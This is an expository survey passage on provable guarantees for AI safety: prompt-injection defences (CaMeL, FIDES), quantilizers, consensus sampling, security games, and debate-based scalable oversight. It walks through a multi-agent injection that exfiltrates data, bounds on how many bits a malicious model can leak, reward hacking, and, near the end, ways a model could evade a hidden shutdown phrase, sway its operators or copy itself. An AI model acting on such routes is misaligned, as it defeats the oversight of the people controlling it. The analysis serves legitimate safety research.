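According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, while completing about as many tasks as before. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a larger drop in completed tasks on the same benchmark, using an agent based on GPT-4o, by now an old model. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking. A rule based on where data came from reduced this to 62.5%, and the rule from FIDES to 33.2%.

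FIDES also includes ways to complete more tasks under strict rules, such as storing untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass on without reading. In Costa and colleagues' own tests with rules in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 professional tasks that require several agents. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

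They also showed that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't compose. In their example, one agent coordinates two others, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. All three run CaMeL. The user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere. The coordinating agent doesn't obey that instruction, but it copies the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and sends the email.

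The repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. This lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. In a test with 949 attacks on each model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this fixed benchmark even without protection, but the theorem also covers attacks that nobody has written yet.

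CaMeL's rules forbid certain actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds checks for requirements that something must happen, such as "every open incident ticket must eventually be closed". Before the agent uses any tool, a program called a model checker examines every path through the plan. If a path leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model can try to repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also covers only the plan, so a ticket can stay open if the tool that should close it fails.

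### Choosing at random from the top 1%

Even if nobody attacks an agent, its goal may leave out something important. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring action. Her *quantilizer* starts from a baseline, such as how likely a sensible person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by how well they achieve the goal, then picks one at random from the top share q, with the same relative probabilities as in the baseline.

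Say q is 1%. The top actions have a total probability of 1% under the baseline, so choosing only among them makes each up to 100 times as likely. All other actions get probability 0. In general, for every action a,

Pr[quantilizer picks a] ≤ (1/q) × Pr[baseline picks a].

Now let c(a) be any cost that the goal ignores, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

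expected cost of quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of baseline.

The guarantee doesn't require knowing c. If a sensible trader would crash the market one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action has no such limit, because that action may cause a crash.

The adversary here is the cost function, which can be the worst possible for the agent. Taylor also proved that the limit can't be improved, as Carey explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the baseline does, a cost function that puts all the cost on that action makes the strategy's expected cost t times the baseline's.

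The inequality resembles the one that defines differential privacy, with 1/q in place of eᵋ, so q = 1% corresponds to ε = ln 100, or about 4.6. But differential privacy limits both increases and decreases in probability, whereas a quantilizer may rule out most actions. This is harmless if the only worry is that bad actions become more likely.

The guarantee is weaker when an agent acts repeatedly. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 1%, a particular sequence of steps can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. If it instead quantilizes once over complete ten-step plans, the factor stays at 100. The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose half of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The baseline's average cost is zero, but the top 1% might contain only costly actions. Carey proved that if hidden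 benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only copying the baseline exactly gives any guarantee.

The limit also applies to unlikely good outcomes. If the baseline would produce a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% produces it with probability at most one in ten million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that an agent that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

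Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. In each, an ordinary learning program found a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, it could trap the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than that program in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory's guarantee applies to the pinball game, which was not the one where quantilizers did best.

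Almost the same guarantee holds for a common way of using language models, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. An answer can be kept only if it turns up in at least one of the n draws, so its chance of being kept is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as such methods optimize harder for a flawed score, the true quality first rises and then falls, and that a broad class of methods can't avoid this. The limit is consistent with that finding, since at n = 1,000 it allows the expected harm to be up to 1,000 times that of a single draw.

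### When only some of the models are safe

A malicious model could hide a secret message in a picture, or a weakness in a long program, so well that nobody could find it by examining the output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. If one model is far more likely than the others to produce a picture, that is a reason to distrust the picture.

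The method takes k models and a limit R on the number of attempts. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without specifying which ones.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output y.
2. Look up the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these, divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, try again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

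Suppose two of three models are safe and would each write a certain sabotaged program with probability 10⁻¹², while the malicious one would write it with probability 1/2. An attempt produces the program with probability about 1/6, and the method then accepts it with probability 10⁻¹² divided by 1/6. The chance that an attempt produces the program and the method accepts it is therefore 10⁻¹², the same as the chance that a safe model writes it.

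The general proof follows the same steps. The division in step 3 cancels the probability of drawing y, so one attempt returns y with a probability equal to the average of its s lowest probabilities. That can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and R attempts gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The guarantee holds for every set of unsafe outputs, so it doesn't require a definition of "unsafe". The paper also uses a simulator to show that the other models can only influence which of R outputs from the safe models is returned, or whether none is. That choice conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits per answer for R = 10. These bits add up over many answers, so a malicious model could in principle leak a 128-bit key in about 37 answers.

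Refusing every request would also be safe by this definition, so it matters how often the method gives an answer. That depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their probabilities for each output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the method gives no answer at most 0.9ᴿ of the time, which is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50. But the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, because there are many ways to word them.

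Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 picture prompts with three sources, one of which hid an invented credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. The method never returned one, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and the attack was deliberately simple. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

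In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai (2025) said that it suits harms a safe model would almost never cause, such as hidden messages. If people can trick every available model into a harmful answer 5% of the time, multiplying by 10 guarantees only that they will succeed at most 50% of the time. Adversaries can often trick many models with the same prompt, so using several models doesn't help much. But an attacker planting a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more than k − s models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by using its record of failed attempts to identify which models are unsafe for a given task.

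### A security game for AI systems

Each guarantee so far covers one kind of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game that could cover any of these harms. The game uses a predicate φ, a rule for deciding whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context. The context is the rest of the model's input, such as the developer's instructions and retrieved documents.

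1. The developer's algorithms select data from a source and train a model, in one or more rounds.
2. Depending on the attack, the adversary may change the training data, see the model or ask it questions.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, if the attack allows it, a context.
4. The model produces a result.
5. The adversary wins if φ(prompt, context, result) is false.

Another rule, ψ, excludes trivial wins. For example, if Eve can rewrite all the training data to say that elephants can fly, getting the model to repeat this doesn't count as a win.

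The definition also includes a *completeness* requirement, so that a useless system doesn't count as a good one. Here nobody interferes with training. An efficient algorithm that can read the data source, but not the model, chooses a prompt and context. The system is p-complete if, for every such algorithm, the result is acceptable with probability at least p. Eve's advantage is then

Pr[Eve wins] − (1 − p).

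If a system is 99% complete and Eve gets an unacceptable result 6% of the time, her advantage is 5 percentage points. The system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage of more than ε.

Completeness is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every efficient way of choosing prompts. For example, an algorithm could multiply two large primes and generate a prompt that requests the factors of their product. The system would fail on nearly every such prompt, unless φ accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

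The referee in this game has to decide whether a result is correct, useful and harmless, while the referee in the encryption game only has to compare Eve's answer with a coin toss. Villa and colleagues accept that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system, and they leave open who supplies φ. They don't prove that any existing model is secure in this game.

### Combining a proposer and a filter

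Villa and colleagues prove a theorem about composition. Suppose φ requires a result to be both harmless and helpful. The developer can build one system that proposes helpful results and a filter that rejects harmful ones. If the filter rejects a result, the user gets an empty answer. The theorem shows that the pair's failure rate is at most the sum of the two systems' failure rates. If the proposer fails 1% of the time and the filter 2%, the pair fails at most 3% of the time. The same bound holds for failure rates under attack.

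The proof wrongly assumes that whenever the pair fails, the proposer or the filter must have failed too. Suppose the proposer's results are always both helpful and harmful, and the filter rejects them all. Both do their jobs perfectly, so the theorem implies that the pair never fails, but the user gets an empty answer every time. Counting an empty answer as acceptable would repair the proof, but then a system that refuses every request would also be complete. It would be better to require the proposer to be harmless most of the time when nobody is attacking it.

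The theorem also needs a filter that withstands attack. Goldwasser and others have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a model can put messages in its answers that a given filter can't detect. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model wouldn't be complete by their definition. If so, someone would have to show that a real model is complete.

### Does protecting training data make a model useless?

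Villa and colleagues also claim that protecting training data in the usual way conflicts with usefulness. They consider a game in which Eve supplies all but one of n training examples, along with two candidates for the last one. The referee picks a candidate by a coin toss and trains the model, and Eve has to say which candidate it was. Her advantage in this game is her chance of winning minus one half. If no adversary has an advantage of more than ε here, they prove that a program which learns to tell cats from dogs is right with probability at most

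1/2 + nε.

The proof is a hybrid argument. It starts with n correctly labelled pictures and swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" one picture at a time. Each swap changes the probability of each answer by at most 2ε, so all n swaps change it by at most 2nε. After the last swap, a program that was right with probability p must give the opposite answer with probability p. The probability of its original answer has then fallen from p to 1 − p, a change of 2p − 1, so 2p − 1 is at most 2nε.

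Villa and colleagues note that if ε is negligible, the program is hardly better than a coin toss. This is why differential privacy doesn't require a negligible advantage. With a privacy loss of 1, it allows a gap of up to 0.46 between how often Eve names a candidate when it is in the data and how often she names it when it isn't. In Villa and colleagues' measure, that is an advantage of 0.23. For 10,000 pictures, their upper limit on the probability that the program is right is then about 2,300, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

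A small example shows that a program can be both private and accurate. Suppose a program can already sort 10,000 pictures into two piles and only has to learn which pile people call "cat". It counts the labels that match one of the two possible answers, which gives either 10,000 or 0. It then adds Laplace noise with an average size of 100, which limits the privacy loss to 0.01, and checks whether the result is above 5,000. The chance of a mistake is about 10⁻²², and Eve's advantage is at most 0.0025.

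Privacy does have a cost in harder tasks, as with VaultGemma, but the theorem doesn't show that it is incompatible with usefulness.

### The guarantees compared

The costs in this table come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | Adversary | Baseline | What it assumes | What is proved | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over noisy images | Anyone who changes an image by less than a fixed distance | The answer for the unchanged image | Enough noisy copies to estimate the vote | The answer stays the same | 67% right on unaltered photos instead of about 76% |
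| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | Anyone who writes text that the agents read | A program based only on trusted information | A trustworthy user and a correct interpreter | Untrusted text can't add steps | About 25 points of task success on average, 14 for the strongest models |
| FIDES | Anyone who writes text the agent reads or observes some of its actions | The same actions with different secrets | Correct labels and a model without randomness | The agent doesn't pass secrets to outsiders directly | 33.2% of tasks instead of 83.7% in one test of its rule with GPT-4o |
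| Quantilizer | Any hidden cost that is never negative | A person's usual choices | A safe baseline | Expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's | Very rare good plans stay rare |
| Consensus sampling | Up to k − s malicious models | The average of the s safest models | At least s safe models, and access to output probabilities | Risk is at most R times the baseline's | No answer when the safe models rarely agree |
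| Proposer and filter of Villa and colleagues | Any efficient attacker with the stated access | The failure rate without an attack | A predicate φ, and security of both parts | Failure rates at most add up, once the gap is repaired | Not measured |

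## Can interactive proofs let a weak judge check a stronger AI?

Villa and colleagues' security game needs a referee who can tell whether an AI's answer is acceptable. People can do that as long as they understand the answers. If an AI drafts a thousand-page contract, a person may have neither the time nor the skill to check it. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors.

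Interactive proofs deal with a similar mismatch. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier doesn't have to trust it. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Shamir's method turns a computation into equations between polynomials, which requires the computation's exact code. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which nobody has code for. Theorists treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an oracle, but a weak verifier can still check them if two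 provers compete.

### A debate about prime numbers

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob are AI systems, and Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16 (there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all the numbers below 16. In each round, Alice splits her claim in two, and Bob picks the part he considers false.

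| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six, she could have given true numbers in every round, and Bob would have had no false number to pick. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,000 rounds.

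Irving and colleagues proved that, for every problem in PSPACE, an efficient judge can get the right answer from a debate between perfect debaters that lasts a polynomial number of moves. Every such problem can be restated as whether Alice can win a game of alternating moves however Bob replies, where a quick check at the end decides the winner. The proof still holds if the judge consults a black box.

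The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he considers wrong. If the circuit has about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for that gate's output and two inputs.

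These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To pick the false half, Bob had to know how many primes it contained, which is infeasible for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and wrote that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### An honest debater with limited time

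Doubly-efficient debate, the method of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, doesn't need an all-powerful honest debater. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which consult human judgement. They proved that there is a protocol in which

- the honest debater needs only about T × log T steps;
- a dishonest debater loses even with unlimited time;
- the judge asks a human a fixed number of questions, however large T is.

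Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the contract example, a person might read one disputed clause.

People don't all give the same answer, so another version of the protocol treats human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study as flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and checks whether about 75% agree.

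Small errors in these percentages could add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore requires that if every percentage shifts by at most x, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × x. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² but not with T. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge still needs roughly 20 million human answers to the disputed question even if K is 1. A more careful analysis might reduce that number, since the proof is mainly about how it grows.

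The honest debater also has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to explore the argument piece by piece, as in the prime-counting debate, and Bob would again have to find the false piece.

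### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a fast test and learns that it isn't, but the test doesn't tell him its factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. He would have to factor the number to find out, and RSA is secure only because that is too hard. Alice can make all ten claims without knowing the factors either.

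This is an *obfuscated argument*. The judge can't reject every argument that Bob says contains a mistake he can't find. An honest Alice may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest Bob could make the same claim about it. In experiments, human debaters built obfuscated arguments for wrong answers to ordinary physics problems.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses that amount if she is wrong.

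Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of 90%. Alice picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob can therefore be certain that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing where the mistake is. In the full protocol, the debate continues with the subclaim Alice picked, and a human decides the last round.

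The general proof makes Alice the auditor in outcome indistinguishability, a test for predictions that Dwork and others developed in their work on fairness. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows like 2³𐞥 for q subclaims. With ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

Bob can also defeat correct arguments by casting a little doubt on many steps, so an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the result. If 17 chosen at random are wrong, the result is sure to change, but each of the 66 has only about a 1/4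 chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. If a conclusion depends on every one of 100 steps, one mistake in a random step overturns it, and each step has only a 1/100 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

A dishonest Alice loses on average even if her argument is unstable. But the protocol rejects a true answer if every argument for it is unstable. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

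### One strategy against every liar

The theorem on prover-estimator debate guarantees that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her on average over many questions. As with ciphers, a better guarantee would let us choose one Bob first and have him beat every dishonest Alice.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, achieved this for the same class of problems. Alice loses immediately if her argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument. Say Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, but in fact most don't. Then at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false one with probability at least 17/66. In general his chance is at least 1/ρ at each level of the argument,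 so with d levels

Pr[Alice loses] ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the probability of catching Alice in one debate is 1/64. About 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch her with 99% probability. Checking every part of the argument would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

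Bob never needs to know which claims are false, so an ordinary program could do his calculation and make the random choices. The judge may therefore not need a second AI.

### Checking a single AI

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. Its protocols use one untrusted AI. Some assume that the final answer stays the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it change, so the verifier can check a random sample of those judgements.

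Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this more efficient by rewinding the AI, as the simulator does in zero-knowledge proofs. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI can't adapt its second answer to the first question because it has no record of that question. In a test, an image classifier stood in for human judgement in computations that consulted it up to 67 million times. The verifier typically needed to consult it only about 76 times. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, which may be hard to rule out for an agent with internet access.

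Some questions don't involve human judgement. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. For instance, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as its proof. The verifier checks the subtraction and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53.

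Chen and colleagues note that soundness holds here for every question and every model. Completeness holds only on average over questions. A badly trained model may often fail to prove correct answers, but it has only a small probability of getting the verifier to accept a wrong one. The method works only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

### What the theorems assume about people and training

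Doubly-efficient debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues are both sound against every dishonest debater if the other debater is honest and a human correctly judges the step where the debate ends. The usual theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, but people make mistakes, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses. If the judge asks enough people, a debate can tolerate some random mistakes, but it can't correct a misconception that most of them share. A dishonest debater could steer the debate towards such a misconception.

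The theorems also show that honest debaters win, but not that training will produce them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of scalable oversight should therefore centre on learning. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train with than prover-estimator debate, because Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on what Alice does. Someone also first has to turn "this AI will do what I want" into a precise claim, and Aaronson suspects in *Theory and AI Alignment* that this is most of the problem.

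### Debates with real judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a simple program as the judge, which had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Unlike most statements in a debate, however, a revealed pixel can't be a lie.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. A weaker Gemini model decided who won. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

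When the researchers trained the model without Bob, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when they trained a model on the right answers. With Bob, accuracy also held up for much longer after its peak. This matters more than the higher peak because in real use nobody would have the right answers, so nobody could tell when to stop training.

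This worked only because the researchers limited Bob's criticism to 150 words. Without the limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so he must have been persuading the judge to reject correct solutions too.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between two statements about little-known topics in science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement didn't help. The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Groups did better,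 reaching 65.3% when the researchers weighted their votes.

Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. This is a problem for training, which needs far more judgements than people can supply.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the AI became stronger.

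## Can a definition of "reveals nothing" become a definition of "does what people want"?

Interactive proofs and debates can check an AI's answer to a precise question, but whether an AI does what people want isn't a precise question yet. The most successful definitions in cryptography mainly specify what a system must not do. For example, a ciphertext must not reveal its message. There are several reasons to doubt that this kind of definition can become a definition of alignment.

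### A system that does nothing

A machine that prints only zeros, whatever its input, never leaks a message. As a way of publishing statistics, it is differentially private with ε = 0. Cryptographers rule out such machines with a separate requirement, which for encryption is that decrypting an encrypted message must return the original message. An AI assistant that printed only zeros would also reveal nothing, but it would not be aligned, because it would not do what people want.

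For an assistant, the separate requirement of usefulness can't be stated in one line. Villa and colleagues leave it to a predicate that somebody else must supply. In their example, a user asks when their next meeting is, and the reply "it is the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless.

One objection to using interactive proofs for alignment, raised by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is that theorems such as Shamir's apply only once someone has put the disputed statement into mathematical form. Aaronson asks how anyone would do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that this is something like 90% of the problem. Researchers who work on mathematical guarantees agree that this part is missing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists what the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, would need for its plan to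 work. The list includes "something to align to", a well-defined function that scores an AI's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. This function would have to exist, even if it were far too slow to use in practice.

Cryptographers can define doing the right thing by comparing a protocol with an ideal functionality, an imagined trusted party that does the task correctly. For an auction, the trusted party would collect the bids, name the highest bidder and reveal nothing else. A protocol that matches it finds the right winner and keeps the losing bids secret, so the definition covers both usefulness and secrecy. However, someone has to write the trusted party's program. That is easy for an auction, but nobody knows how to do it for "be a good assistant", so the objection remains.

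A definition that compares the AI with a trusted baseline leaves less to specify. The designer of a quantilizer, for example, doesn't have to write down what counts as harm. But the guarantee is weaker, because an AI that causes at most a certain multiple of the harm that sensible people would cause may still not do what anyone wants. The guarantee also helps least with tasks that no trusted person can do, which are the tasks where people most want an AI's help.

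### Bad things and good things

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property a program can have. A *safety property* forbids something bad from ever happening, and a *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider defined both formally in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of runs.

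- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can repair the damage.
- A property is a liveness property if every beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it.

"The agent never sends an email without Alice's approval" is a safety property, because nobody can undo the violation once the email is sent. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because the answer could still come after a year of silence. An agent that does nothing satisfies the first and fails the second.

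Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines one safety property with one liveness property. For example, "the report goes out, but not before Alice approves it" combines the safety property that the report doesn't go out before she approves it with the liveness property that it eventually goes out.

In the general proof, a run is hopeless if it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property P. The safety part of P is "the run is never hopeless", and the liveness part is "the run satisfies P or is hopeless". A run that meets both conditions satisfies P. The second condition is a liveness property because any beginning of a run either has a continuation that satisfies P or is already hopeless.

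Alignment's need for liveness as well as safety does not explain why cryptographic methods are hard to apply to it, because a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every request gets an answer within a minute" is a safety property, since after a minute without an answer the violation is final, and an agent that does nothing violates it. "Every request gets a good answer" is hard to define because of the word "good". "The agent never does any harm" is a safety property and has the same problem with the word "harm". Alpern and Schneider themselves thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

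### Secrecy is not a property of one run

Secrecy is neither a safety property nor a liveness property in this sense. Suppose a program prints 1, and Tom's secret bit is also 1. Whether the program leaked his secret depends on what it would have printed in a different run, where the bit was 0. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore defines a *hyperproperty* as a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

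All the information-flow rules that Clarkson and Schneider examined are hyperproperties. Semantic security, zero-knowledge and differential privacy are too, since each compares what an observer sees in two situations.

Narrowing what a program may do can break a hyperproperty, but not an ordinary property. For example, a design might let a program print 0, 1 or Tom's secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever his bit is, so an observer can't infer it. A programmer then completes the design by always printing Tom's bit. The design already allowed every run of the finished program, so the program keeps all the design's safety and liveness properties, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, if a developer proves that a model keeps secrets and then narrows its behaviour, the proof may no longer apply.

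Honesty could mean several things in these terms. "The assistant never states a falsehood" is a safety property if someone can recognize falsehoods. "It never states what it believes to be false" is one too, but only if the description of each state includes the assistant's beliefs, which are hard to read. Other kinds of honesty are hyperproperties because they compare runs, much like the rule that a program's public output must not depend on a secret. For example, an assistant might have to give the same factual answer whatever the user hopes to hear, or behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. The requirement about tests matters most to Aaronson, who expects that any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful and honest, which leaves open whether it will act that way after release.

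Accepting shutdown also has an easy part and a hard part. "The agent takes no action after the off command" is a safety property that people can check by watching the agent. But an agent could obey this rule and still persuade its operators never to give the command, or start a copy of itself beforehand. A ban on any influence over the operators' decision would be a hyperproperty, because it compares what they do with what they would have done without that influence. It would also be too strict, because it would forbid an agent from honestly reporting its own malfunction, which makes the operators more likely to switch it off.

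Helpfulness is partly a liveness property if users should eventually get an answer, and partly a hyperproperty if the answers only have to be good on average, but these classifications don't determine which answers are helpful.

### The attacker may be the stronger side

In encryption, Alice and Bob have two advantages over Eve. They have a key she doesn't know, and with little computation they can make it too long for her to guess. The people overseeing a misaligned AI might have neither advantage. The AI may itself be the attacker, it may have more computing power than its overseers can match, and it could use cryptography to hide things from them.

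Aaronson considers giving the defenders a secret phrase that makes a model shut down. A developer could train the model to respond to the phrase, and disguise it in the model's parameters so well that even the model couldn't find it in any realistic time. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that this kind of hidden behaviour is provably possible for certain types of model, under cryptographic assumptions. Aaronson says other researchers have since found technical problems with that paper.

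A model might evade even a perfectly hidden shutdown phrase without finding it. It could wrap itself in a program that replaces anything resembling a shutdown with something else, or train a second AI with the same goals and no secret phrase. Aaronson's open problem is to define an "unremovable" command, one that a model can remove only by giving up abilities that serve its goals.

However, the one-time pad, differential privacy and interactive proofs all hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power, and some theorems about debate extend this to questions that depend on human judgement. Overseers can also read all of a model's parameters, run it on any input and restore it to an earlier state, none of which Alice can do to Eve. These powers would be a large advantage if people could work out from the parameters what the model will do.

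### Too many inputs to check

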